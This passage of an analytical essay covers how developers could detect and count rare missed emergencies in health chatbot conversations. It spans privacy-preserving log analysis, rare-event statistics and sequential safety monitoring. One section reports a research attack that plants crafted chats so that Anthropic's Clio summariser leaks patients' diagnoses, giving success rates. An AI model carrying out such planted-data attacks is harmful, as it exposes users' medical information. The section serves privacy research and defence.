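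Clio groups conversations by similarity, so it would probably not group the harmful ones together. It would put a conversation in which the chatbot missed a brain haemorrhage with conversations about ordinary headaches, and the summary would describe the headaches.

Clio can also classify conversations using multiple-choice questions and count the answers. A developer could ask whether the user described an emergency and whether the chatbot directed them to immediate care. This would work better than clustering, but Anthropic suppresses small counts here too, so three missed emergencies after an update might never appear. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, which would protect privacy better but hide more of the rare cases.

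When Anthropic looks for people who break its rules, its safety team runs Clio without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts and read flagged conversations. A search for individual missed emergencies would need similar exceptions to these privacy protections. Users would then depend on the developer to control who sees their conversations and what those people do with them.

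Clio could be more useful for finding what a grading model overlooks. For each cluster, Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged conversations with how concerning another model rated them. The two measures mostly agreed (correlation 0.71), but the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. A similar comparison for health might show that a grading model rarely flags chats about breathlessness in pregnancy, without anyone having to read an individual chat.

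### An attack on Clio

Annamalai and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could extract a patient's diagnosis from Clio's summaries. They ran their own copy of Clio on public chats mixed with their invented medical ones, and added others designed to make Clio reveal a particular patient's disease. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom.

When Clio ran on Claude models, the attack identified the disease of 39 of the 100 patients, compared with 22 for an informed guess without Clio's output. A more cautious version gave an answer for only 17 patients but was right every time. In a larger test with 100,000 chats and five known symptoms, the cautious attack exposed 2% of the patients. Across four families of models, 163 clusters had given away a disease, and the model that checks summaries for private information did not flag any of them.

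Anthropic considers an attack using planted chats possible but far too difficult for the reward. It announces the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant the chats or what question the researchers were asking. The planted chats would also have to be selected in a random sample and get past human review. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the outside groups' results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not consider attackers who plant conversations, and that publishing more results gives people more reason to attempt the attack.

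Anthropic's defence is reasonable for occasional studies. It would be weaker for a permanent search for missed emergencies, because an attacker would know what the search was looking for and could plant chats at any time.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee that does not depend on a language model removing the right details. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results E,

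Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. If δ (delta) is zero and ε is 0.1, including one person's record can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely. If ε is 1, the limit is 2.7 times. A δ above zero allows a small departure from these limits.

Suppose a developer wants to publish the number of users for whom its chatbot missed an emergency last week. It counts each user at most once, so adding or removing one person changes the total by at most 1. The developer then adds a random number z from a Laplace distribution with density (ε/2)e^(−ε|z|) and standard deviation √2/ε. Changing the true count by 1 shifts the distribution of the published total by 1, which changes its density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε. The published total therefore satisfies the definition of differential privacy with δ equal to zero.

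| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1.4 | 14 |
| 95% range of published values if the true count is 1,000 | 997 to 1,003 | 970 to 1,030 |
| 95% range of published values if the true count is 3 | 0 to 6 | −27 to 33 |
| Chance of publishing 3 or more if the true count is 0 | 2.5% | 37% |

The noise barely affects a count of 1,000 at either setting. At an epsilon of 0.1, it swamps a count of 3, so a reader could not tell three missed emergencies from none.

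A large developer's weekly total would therefore remain useful, but a detailed breakdown might not. Dividing the 1,270 weekly missed emergencies from the earlier illustration among 20 languages and ten types of symptom would leave an average of about six per cell. Repeated publication also weakens privacy, because under the simplest accounting the epsilons add up. To keep the total epsilon at 1 over a year of weekly reports, a developer would have to limit each report to an epsilon of 1/52, which would raise the standard deviation of the noise to about 74.

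Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania as a differentially private alternative to Clio. It adds noise when forming clusters and estimating their size, then writes each summary from a few common keywords instead of from the conversations. Between the weakest privacy setting and the strongest, the share of a Clio-like system's topics that Urania recovered fell from 72% to 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The researchers could not determine which topics disappeared first, but rare ones probably did, because noise hides small clusters most easily.

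Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. With Claude models, 48% of the cautious attack's answers were correct at an epsilon of 25 and 65% at an epsilon of 50, compared with 100% against Clio. This improvement is encouraging because both settings offer much weaker privacy than is usual in practice.

*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images with a total epsilon of at most 0.04. This shows that strong privacy is practical for studying common uses of a chatbot. But the study dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, and the noise added for privacy prevented precise comparisons of some prompt features.

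Urania protects each conversation separately, so someone who asks about the same chest pain in 30 conversations has much weaker protection than someone who asks once. The developer could prevent this by counting each person once, but it would need to know which conversations came from the same account.

### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment can, at least in principle, stop the developer from reading the original logs, which differential privacy does not do. It is a protected area of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory and lets outsiders verify which program it is running.

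Google uses this hardware to study its Recorder app, which transcribes speech on Pixel phones. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains that the phone encrypts each transcript and attaches a list of permitted analyses. A key service, which also runs in secure hardware, releases the decryption key only to the programs on that list. A small language model then sorts the transcripts by topic, and Google receives only noisy totals, with an epsilon of 1 in the published example. Google publishes the code so that outsiders can check what the system does.

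A chatbot developer could use the same design to count missed emergencies. The approved program would grade each conversation and release only totals, such as the number of missed emergencies for each model version. According to *πCreds* (2026), many language models run almost as fast in secure hardware as outside it, so speed may not be a serious obstacle. The bigger problem is that clinicians could not read a conversation to check its grade. If the total doubled after an update, they could not read the new cases to find out why.

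The hardware also has weaknesses. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the length of encrypted data and the timing of processing can still leak information. SecurityWeek reported that researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech had used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD secure hardware.

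That attack requires physical access to the machine, so it is of little use to a remote hacker. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that users must trust the cloud operator to guard the machines. If the chatbot's developer also owns the data centre, users are trusting the same company the hardware was meant to restrain. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a newer design that adds cryptographic protection so that less depends on any one party.

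### Transcripts donated with consent

If users consent, clinicians can read the full text of their conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella obtained users' ChatGPT histories with consent. Researchers could also ask these users what happened after the conversation. Anthropic does something related in its research interviews, where it may combine participants' answers with summaries of how they use Claude.

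Donated collections are too small to measure a rare failure. At the rates assumed for Clio above, the 15,555 health conversations in that study would contain about one missed emergency. Donors may also differ from other users. People can withhold their most embarrassing chats, and users who died cannot donate theirs, although a relative with access to the account might.

Donations are more useful for checking the other methods. Clinicians could grade donated conversations and compare their grades with the output of the program running in secure hardware. Developers could also ask users whose conversations the software has flagged, and a random sample of other users, whether a clinician may read their conversations.

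Donors may also disclose things about other people, such as a child's seizures or a husband's drinking. Publishing the transcripts makes this worse, because those people never agreed to it. WildChat collected a million conversations by offering free access to GPT models. According to Annamalai and colleagues, several sensitive chats have since disappeared from the collection. This protects the people in them, but a search for missed emergencies may need some of those chats.

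### Conversations that never reach the analysis

All these methods can analyse only the conversations that a developer keeps and is allowed to use. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results, along with organisations whose contracts forbid storing their data. Google analyses Recorder transcripts only from people who have switched on the "Improve for everyone" setting. Google also says that only the user can access their data in its Private AI Compute service, so a chatbot that ran entirely on such a service might leave no logs to search.

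Opt-outs and temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, can distort the results because people do not use them at random. Suppose a chatbot misses 1,000 emergencies, 400 of them involving suicidal thoughts, illegal drugs or other stigmatised subjects. If half of those 400 occur in temporary chats that the developer cannot analyse, but only a tenth of the other 600 do, the logs will contain 740 missed emergencies. Those involving stigmatised subjects will make up 27% of the total instead of 40%, and the developer may put too little effort into fixing them.

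Deletion periods mainly affect cases that come to light late, such as those reported after a long hospital stay. After deleting the text, a developer could keep weekly counts of health conversations, flagged cases and confirmed failures. The developer could also count the conversations it could not analyse, without looking at their content, to show how much of the chatbot's use the results cover.

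A separate space for health questions could make relevant conversations easier to find. OpenAI launched one, Health in ChatGPT, in July 2026, and CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* describes it as a dedicated place for people who ask ChatGPT for health advice. But someone with sudden chest pain may type into whichever chat is open, so a developer that searched only the health space would miss some emergencies. People who share their records may also be more likely to have a long-term illness. If the developer promised never to review the health space, it could lose some of its most detailed health conversations.

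### Anonymity or a warning

If a developer discovers a missed emergency in time, it may want to warn the user. The jAImes team kept its service anonymous even after the missed suicidal message, and so gave up the ability to do this. Lange and colleagues argue that anonymity makes stigmatised problems easier to disclose and limits the data the service holds.

Keeping users anonymous could be the right choice. Suppose 1,000 users have suicidal thoughts and the chatbot responds well to 95% of those who mention them. If the service is anonymous and everyone writes openly, 950 people get a good response. If the service knows who its users are and staff reach half of those the chatbot fails, it helps 97.5% of the people who disclose. But it would help fewer than 950 people if more than about 2.6% of the users kept quiet because they were no longer anonymous.

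These numbers are invented, and the balance may differ for a heart attack, because people find it less embarrassing to mention. Knowing who the user is also helps only if the warning arrives quickly. The jAImes team graded its conversations after 129 days, so a name and phone number would have made little difference to someone in immediate danger.

Software can sometimes warn a user, through a message in the chat or a phone notification, without any employee learning who they are. The warning would not reach someone who used the chatbot anonymously on the web and never returned. False alarms that told thousands of healthy people to go to hospital would frighten them and fill emergency departments.

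### The objection to monitoring at all

Some people may object to monitoring even if no data leaks. People who confide in a chatbot because they believe nobody is watching may leave out embarrassing symptoms if they learn that they are being monitored. The chatbot's advice would then get worse, and the logs would be less informative. Software that searches logs for signs of heart attacks could also search for abortions or drug use, and a government might demand the results. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find Clio invasive and that people could misuse such a tool in ways that threaten civil liberties. They also discussed government access to data with outside experts on privacy and civil liberties.

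They reply that testing before release can't anticipate every use or risk, and that it is better to be open about such a system than to build it in secret. Many developers also already store these conversations. Refusing to analyse them would leave the risk of theft or misuse in place and lose a chance to detect missed emergencies, such as a chatbot telling people with strokes to go to bed after an update.

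This reply justifies counting failures more easily than reading conversations, keeping them longer or linking them to medical records, all of which expose users further. A developer could answer much of the objection by grading conversations with software, publishing only totals with random noise added, and letting clinicians read a small sample under strict controls. It would also need to rule out using the results for advertising or passing them to insurers. Users have little way to check such promises, so outside auditors would need access to the working system as well as the published results.

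## How much data does it take to measure a rare failure?

If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 230 million weekly health users described an emergency, and the chatbot missed 1% of those emergencies, it would miss 2,300 a week. Both rates are hypothetical. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) has since put the number of weekly health users above 300 million, which would raise the total above 3,000.

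Such a failure would still be hard to find by reading conversations. If each user has one conversation, only one in 100,000 contains a missed emergency. A clinician who read 1,000 random conversations a week would find one about every two years.

### When reviewers find no failures

Reviewers who find nothing in a random sample can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a share p of conversations contain a missed emergency, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

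(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To exclude a rate of one in 100,000, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 conversations without finding a failure. If they found one failure, the upper limit on the rate would rise to about 4.7/n.

Drug-safety staff use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far below it.

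In the audit of the mental-health chatbot Ash, clinicians read 600 random conversations and found none in which a user at risk went without crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues therefore put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/600, or 0.5%, which would still allow 5,000 failures per million conversations. Only six of the 600 conversations mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so the sample provides even less evidence about how Ash responds to people at risk. For those six cases, solving (1 − p)^6 = 0.05 gives an upper limit of 39% on the failure rate.

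Stamatis and colleagues also estimate that the whole set of 20,000 conversations contains between 3 and 5.5 failures, far fewer than the 100 that the 0.5% limit would allow. They divided the three known failures by the grading model's sensitivity, using 100% for the low end of the range and the lower confidence limit of 54% for the high end. This estimate is right only if the grading model detects the cases Ash mishandles as reliably as the cases Ash handles well, which the random sample could not show.

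Reading 300,000 conversations is expensive but possible. At five minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 13 clinicians. OpenAI reports that its physicians have already reviewed more than 700,000 example responses. However, the rule of three only works with a random sample of real conversations.

### Why most flags are false alarms

A detector can greatly reduce the reading. Suppose one million conversations include 100 missed emergencies, and a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%:

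| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| All other conversations | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,079 | 989,921 | 1,000,000 |

The detector is right about 99% of conversations, but only one in 126 of those it flags is a missed emergency. Clinicians who read all 10,079 flagged conversations would find 80 missed emergencies, compared with about one if they read the same number chosen at random.

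False alarms matter more when a developer estimates a rate from the number of flags. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector with a specificity of 99.99% would flag about the same share of messages even if nobody had either condition. OpenAI called the estimate an initial analysis and warned that small differences in measurement could change such numbers significantly.

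### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

If a developer knows the detector's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards from the share of conversations flagged to the true rate. The flagged share, or apparent rate, is the sum of the true alarms and the false ones:

apparent rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests:

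true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the table above, the apparent rate is 1.0079%. The correction gives (0.010079 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1), which is 0.0001, or 100 missed emergencies per million. This is correct only because the example uses the exact specificity.

If the specificity is really 99.1%, the same flags imply 1,364 missed emergencies per million, almost fourteen times the original estimate. If it is 98.9%, the formula gives a negative number. Sensitivity matters much less. If it is 70% instead of 80%, the estimate rises by 14%.

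This happens because safe conversations outnumber missed emergencies by about 10,000 to one, so a tiny change in how often the detector misjudges a safe conversation can outweigh all the true cases. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

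Here p is the apparent rate among n conversations, θ is the true rate, and Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity. Clinicians estimate specificity from m₀ safe conversations and sensitivity from m₁ missed emergencies. When θ is 0.0001, the specificity term has a weight of almost 1 and the sensitivity term a weight of one in 100 million.

The Ash audit shows the effect with real data. In December 2025, the grading model flagged 224 of 10,000 conversations, or 2.24%. Its specificity in the random sample was 99.2%, with a confidence interval from 98.1% to 99.7%. Assuming a sensitivity of 100%, correcting for false positives gives an estimate that 1.4% of conversations involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but the uncertainty in specificity alone means the figure could be anywhere from 0.35% to 1.9%.

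Negative corrected rates also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tried the correction on a film catalogue with only three labelled examples for estimating specificity, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. Some researchers replace a negative rate with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does. For missed emergencies, that zero would mean only that the false alarms had hidden the failures.

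The correction cannot help if the detector never flags anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the automated quality check on a food-ordering chatbot. The check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in that batch. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the grading model recorded a suspected bug in 125, but the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so none of these records affected the result. A health chatbot's developer should make sure the final count includes the problems its grading model records.

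For a failure this rare, reviewing random conversations can require fewer labels than using a detector. Suppose a developer wants to estimate a rate of 100 per million to within about 50 per million. Random review would need about 154,000 conversations. With a detector, clinicians would have to label about 24 million safe conversations just to keep the error from estimating its specificity that small. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a corrected detector gives a better estimate than human review with the same number of labels. At one missed emergency per 10,000 conversations and a sensitivity of 80%, the detector's specificity would have to exceed about 99.995%.

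### Sampling what the detector passed

Clinicians can avoid most of the specificity problem by reading the flagged conversations, because they then exclude the false alarms from the count. They also need to sample the unflagged conversations to estimate what the detector missed. This is stratified sampling. The developer divides all conversations into groups that do not overlap, takes a random sample from each, and multiplies each group's failure rate by its size:

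estimated total = sum of (conversations in group × failures found / conversations sampled)

In the jAImes study, the specialists found four critical errors in 100 conversations sampled from the 1,803 that the grading model had rated good. Each sampled conversation represents about 18, so the four errors imply about 72 among all 1,803. Lange and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 9.8% for the error rate, or 29 to 177 errors. The estimate covers critical errors such as wrong drug advice, not missed emergencies.

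Lange and colleagues warn against calculating a single incidence by adding the five critical events from the flagged conversations to the four from the sample. The two reviews covered different sets of conversations, and each of the four events represents many others. Adding five to the estimated 72 would also be invalid, because a conversation could be both flagged and rated good, and some lower-rated conversations had no human review. A future study could produce a valid total by sampling every group and reviewing all the samples the same way.

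The relative precision of an estimated failure rate depends mainly on how many failures reviewers find, so a much larger sample can still leave a wide range if it contains few failures. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) checked 4,800 conversations that a language model had labelled non-toxic and that a second check had not flagged. Reviewers found four mistakes, the same number as in the jAImes sample. The rate was 0.083%, with an interval from 0.023% to 0.213%. The upper limit is about nine times the lower one, compared with about six times for jAImes. To estimate a rare rate to within about 20% of its value, reviewers need to find roughly 100 failures. If failures occur in one conversation in 10,000, that means reading about a million random conversations.

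The GitHub study also shows why group sizes matter. Its reviewers checked another 200 unflagged conversations that the model had labelled toxic and found seven mistakes, bringing the total to 11 in 5,000 conversations. That is 0.22%, but the study's estimate for all unflagged conversations is 0.105%. The first figure is too high because conversations labelled toxic made up a much larger share of the sample than of the full set.

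In the example with one million conversations, most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group. Suppose clinicians read all 10,079 flagged conversations and find the 80 missed emergencies there, then read 10,000 of the 989,921 unflagged ones. There is an 82% chance that they will find none of the 20 missed emergencies in the unflagged group. By the rule of three, that group could still contain up to 297, so the total could be from 80 to 377. If the sample included one of the 20, it would add about 99 to the estimated total.

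The developer can improve on this by sampling more heavily where the detector was unsure. In the Ash audit, one such group was the 318 September conversations that received only one or two flags out of four. Stamatis and colleagues found no failures among them, which limits the rate in that group to about 0.94%. This sampling helps only if the hidden failures are among the uncertain conversations, and the detector may misclassify an unusual emergency with high confidence.

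### Comparing two versions of a chatbot

A developer that updates its chatbot needs to know whether missed emergencies have become more common. This takes more data than showing that the rate is below some limit, because chance affects the counts for both versions. For two failure rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of random conversations to review for each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

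The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Detecting a rise from one to two failures in 10,000 conversations requires about 235,000 conversations for each version. We would expect about 24 failures from the old version and 47 from the new one.

| Original failure rate | Reviews without a failure needed to exclude this rate | Reviews per version to detect a doubling | Reviews per version to detect a 50% rise |
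|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,300 | 7,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 23,500 | 78,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 235,000 | 785,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.35 million | 7.8 million |

The developer could reduce the number of conversations clinicians have to read by finding emergencies first and then checking how the chatbot answered them. It would need only about 390 emergencies per version to detect a rise in the miss rate among emergencies from 5.5% to 11%. If emergencies make up one in 1,000 conversations, and a detector that uses only the user's messages has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, clinicians would have to read about 4,500 flagged conversations per version to find 390 emergencies. The comparison would not cover emergencies that the detector missed.

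Comparing the number of flags before and after an update, without involving clinicians, can mislead because the new version may write in a style that the grading model judges less accurately. If the detector's specificity fell from 99% to 98.9%, it would raise about 1,000 more false alarms per million conversations. A developer that still corrected for a specificity of 99% would conclude that missed emergencies had risen from 100 to about 1,370 per million, even though only the writing style had changed.

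Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of error in a comparison of two models on biology questions. When he used the same estimates of sensitivity and specificity for both models, the corrected result was in the wrong direction, with high confidence. He recommends measuring the grading model's accuracy separately for each model before trusting a shared correction.

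The same caution applies to OpenAI's report that flagged factuality issues in ChatGPT's health responses fell by 71% in two months. With billions of health messages a week, chance can hardly explain the fall. If the monitor's accuracy stayed the same, factuality issues actually fell by at least 71%, because a constant number of false alarms would have made the fall look smaller. But the announcement does not give the monitor's sensitivity or specificity for either period. The figure also covers factual errors, which can rise or fall independently of missed emergencies.

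### Monitoring week by week

A developer would not want to wait for 235,000 reviews if a new version was plainly worse. It could test the data every week, but each additional test increases the risk of a false alarm. With 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 93%.

The CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink draws on the electronic records of several US health systems. When it began checking new vaccines weekly, it needed a method that accounted for repeated checks, because each one adds another chance of a false alarm. It adopted the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) describes the version for rare events.

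The test assumes that the number of events follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. Let μ be the number expected so far if the product is no worse than before, and c the number observed. If the product has multiplied the risk by R, the data are e^((1 − R)μ) × R^c times as likely as they would be with no increase. The value of R that makes this ratio largest is c/μ. Substituting it and taking the logarithm gives the log-likelihood ratio (LLR):

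LLR = μ − c + c × ln(c/μ)

The ratio counts as zero when c is no greater than μ. Investigators signal a problem when the ratio reaches a critical value they set before monitoring begins. They also decide how many events a signal requires and when to stop if there is no signal. If they require at least three observed events and stop after 20 expected ones, Kulldorff and Silva's critical value is 3.29.

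Suppose that under the old version of a chatbot, clinicians confirmed an average of one missed emergency a week among a fixed number of flagged conversations. With the detector described earlier, they would need to read about 126 flags a week. After an update, the counts might look like this:

| Week | Expected so far (μ) | Confirmed so far (c) | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 2.30 |
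| 5 | 5 | 11 | 2.67 |
| 6 | 6 | 14 | 3.86 |

The ratio passes 3.29 in the sixth week, and the developer investigates. With these settings, the test would detect a true doubling of the rate 94% of the time, after an average of 6.6 expected events, or about six and a half weeks here. A fourfold rise would take about ten days to detect. The test would detect a 50% rise only 49% of the time.

Kulldorff and Silva argue that the speed of a signal matters more after release than in a clinical trial, because a trial exposes only its participants, while a product on the market may keep harming people outside the monitoring system. They found it reasonable to require three to six events before signalling. Allowing a signal after a single event requires a higher critical value, which can delay detection of moderate increases in risk.

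*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested sequential analysis on past data covering more than 43 million vaccinated people. For heart inflammation after a first mRNA dose in people aged 18 to 39, the test would have signalled on 30 September 2021, when there had been 11 cases and about 1.6 were expected. The Korean authorities recognised the link in March 2022. Foreign reports had already led doctors to look for the condition, which may have strengthened the signal. Live monitoring could also have been slower, because insurance claims can take three to six months to become available. A chatbot developer has its logs immediately, but clinicians need time to read them.

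The test depends on the expected number being right. If a developer based its estimate of one a week on 20 cases over 20 weeks, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.5. The expected number can also change with the mix of users. A severe flu season could double the number of emergencies, and therefore the number missed, even if the chatbot performed as before. The developer could adjust for this by multiplying the old miss rate by the number of emergencies users describe each week.

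*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how a changing baseline distorted an early trial run of the Vaccine Safety Datalink. Recorded seizure rates had been changing over time, which made an older whooping-cough vaccine look less likely to cause seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had shown. Jeong and colleagues guarded against such problems by also testing for an intestinal condition that vaccines should not cause, and found no signal. A chatbot developer could similarly check whether the share of users whose first message describes an emergency changes after an update. The update should not affect that share, so a jump would point to a change in the users or the detector.

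Past data can also change after a test. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential methods assume the data from earlier tests stay fixed. Conversation logs may violate this assumption when a reviewer reverses a decision or a user deletes a chat. A developer could keep the original weekly counts and record revisions separately to check whether an earlier signal would still have appeared with the revised data.

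A grading model could reduce the human labelling that sequential monitoring needs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested a method that combines a few human labels with labels from a language model. This method raised the alarm at about step 500, and the comparison method at about step 530. The true error rate had crossed the limit at step 280, so most of the delay remained. The test used a question-answering model that failed often, and the method would have less to learn from if failures were rare.

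### Several conversations from the same user

The sample sizes above hold only if conversations are independent. But someone with a chronic illness may ask about the same symptoms dozens of times, and the chatbot may make the same mistake each time. If each user contributes m conversations and ρ is the correlation between failures in one user's conversations, n conversations contain about as much information as n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.2, a sample of 300,000 conversations is equivalent to about 107,000 independent ones. Finding no failures would then rule out failure rates above about one in 36,000, rather than above one in 100,000.

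The simplest remedy is to select users at random and review one conversation from each, although this measures the risk to a typical user and gives less weight to heavy users. A developer can instead keep all the conversations and calculate the confidence interval by repeatedly resampling users, each with all their conversations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used this approach for reviews of scientific papers, resampling whole papers 10,000 times.

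Neither remedy was possible for jAImes because its users are anonymous. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether the conversations were independent. Clustering clearly affected the feedback, as 12 of the 38 negative ratings came from two unusually long conversations.

### Subgroups and frequent updates

An acceptable overall rate can hide a serious problem in one language or for one type of symptom. If a developer divides 300,000 conversations equally among 20 languages and ten types of symptom, each of the 200 groups has 1,500. Even if a group shows no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate is still one in 500.

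Testing every group also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% level, about ten of the 200 groups would appear to have a problem by chance. A developer can prevent this by dividing the 5% by 200, but detecting a rise from one to two in 10,000 would then take about 608,000 reviews per version in each group. Jeong and colleagues made no such adjustment for the many combinations of age, dose and vaccine they tested, and they describe their signals as a reason for further study. A developer could likewise skip the adjustment and treat any signals as a reason for further study, or choose a few high-risk groups in advance, such as pregnant women and parents of infants, and review more of their conversations.

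Frequent updates limit how long the developer can collect data on each version. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant to free users in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May. If a version lasts ten weeks and clinicians expect one confirmed failure a week, MaxSPRT has a 73% chance of detecting a doubling of the failure rate and a 32% chance of detecting a 50% rise, according to Kulldorff and Silva's calculations. If clinicians read about 630 flagged conversations a week instead of 126, they would expect five failures a week. They would almost certainly detect a doubling, usually within two weeks, and would have an 83% chance of detecting a 50% rise.

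Starting a new test for each version also raises the chance of a false alarm. With six updates a year and a 5% risk for each, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 26%. That is probably acceptable in exchange for catching a dangerous update early. The developer could also release the new version to a small share of users first and compare both versions during the same weeks, so that a flu season wouldn't distort the result.

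### When reviewers disagree

Clinicians make mistakes too, and when a failure is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false cases than real ones. If clinicians wrongly labelled one in 1,000 safe conversations as a missed emergency, a sample of 235,000 would contain about 235 false cases and 24 real ones. A second clinician could check every positive label cheaply, since there would be only about 260. Some conversations labelled safe would also need a second reading to find the emergencies that the first clinician overlooked.

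How often clinicians agree depends on what they have to judge. In the Ash audit, they agreed on 97% of the cases they both reviewed, but they mostly had to judge whether a user had mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm. OpenAI's experts agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on a harder question, whether responses to mental-health conversations were desirable. Judging how soon a patient needs care can be just as difficult, as in the disputed asthma case from the Mount Sinai test.

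The jAImes study can't show how often its two specialists would have agreed, because each rated a different half of the sample. They initially marked five conversations as containing a critical error and confirmed four after discussion. Changing one decision changes the estimated total among all 1,803 conversations by 18.

Disagreement can also change the result of a comparison. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) calculated how many labels would have to change to remove a measured difference between two test conditions. For one comparison, it was seven out of 600. The comparison of chatbot versions described above is even more fragile. If reviewers found 24 failures in 235,000 conversations with the old version and 47 in 235,000 with the new one, the rise would be statistically significant, but relabelling eight of the 47 as safe would make it non-significant.

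Developers could publish this number with each comparison, along with results under both a strict and a broad definition of a missed emergency. Reviewers should also label conversations without seeing the grading model's verdict, as they did for the random sample in the Ash audit. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the model's verdict, which may have biased the human labels towards that verdict. In a search for missed emergencies, this bias would make the detector look more accurate than it is and hide the failures it overlooked.

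## Can conversations be linked to what happened to the patient?

Even if reviewers agreed about every conversation, they would be counting only bad advice, not injuries. Five quantities determine the number of injuries, and researchers can estimate at most the first three from chat logs. The other two are the share of affected users who delay care and the share of those delays that cause injury. Both depend on what happens after the user closes the chat, so measuring them requires record linkage, which means matching a person's conversations to their later medical records.

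### Telephone triage lines

Health services have already linked advice given by phone to what happened to the patient. NHS 111 is England's free telephone line for urgent health problems. Its call handlers, who are not clinicians, follow software that ends in a recommendation, from self-care to an ambulance. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* (Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues, 2022) followed 40,261 adults in the north of England who called with symptoms of COVID-19 between March and June 2020.

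The Yorkshire Ambulance Service, which took the calls, sent callers' details to NHS Digital, which managed national health data. NHS Digital looked up each caller's emergency visits, hospital admissions, critical care and death registration. The same code then replaced a caller's identity in every dataset, so the researchers could follow each person across the datasets without knowing who they were. Every NHS patient has a unique number, and fewer than 2% of the call records lacked one. Both organisations removed the records of people who had registered an objection to the use of their data.

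| Advice on the first call | Callers | Died or needed organ support within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance or urgent assessment | 15,925 | 890 (5.6%) |
| Self-care or non-urgent assessment | 24,335 | 310 (1.3%) |

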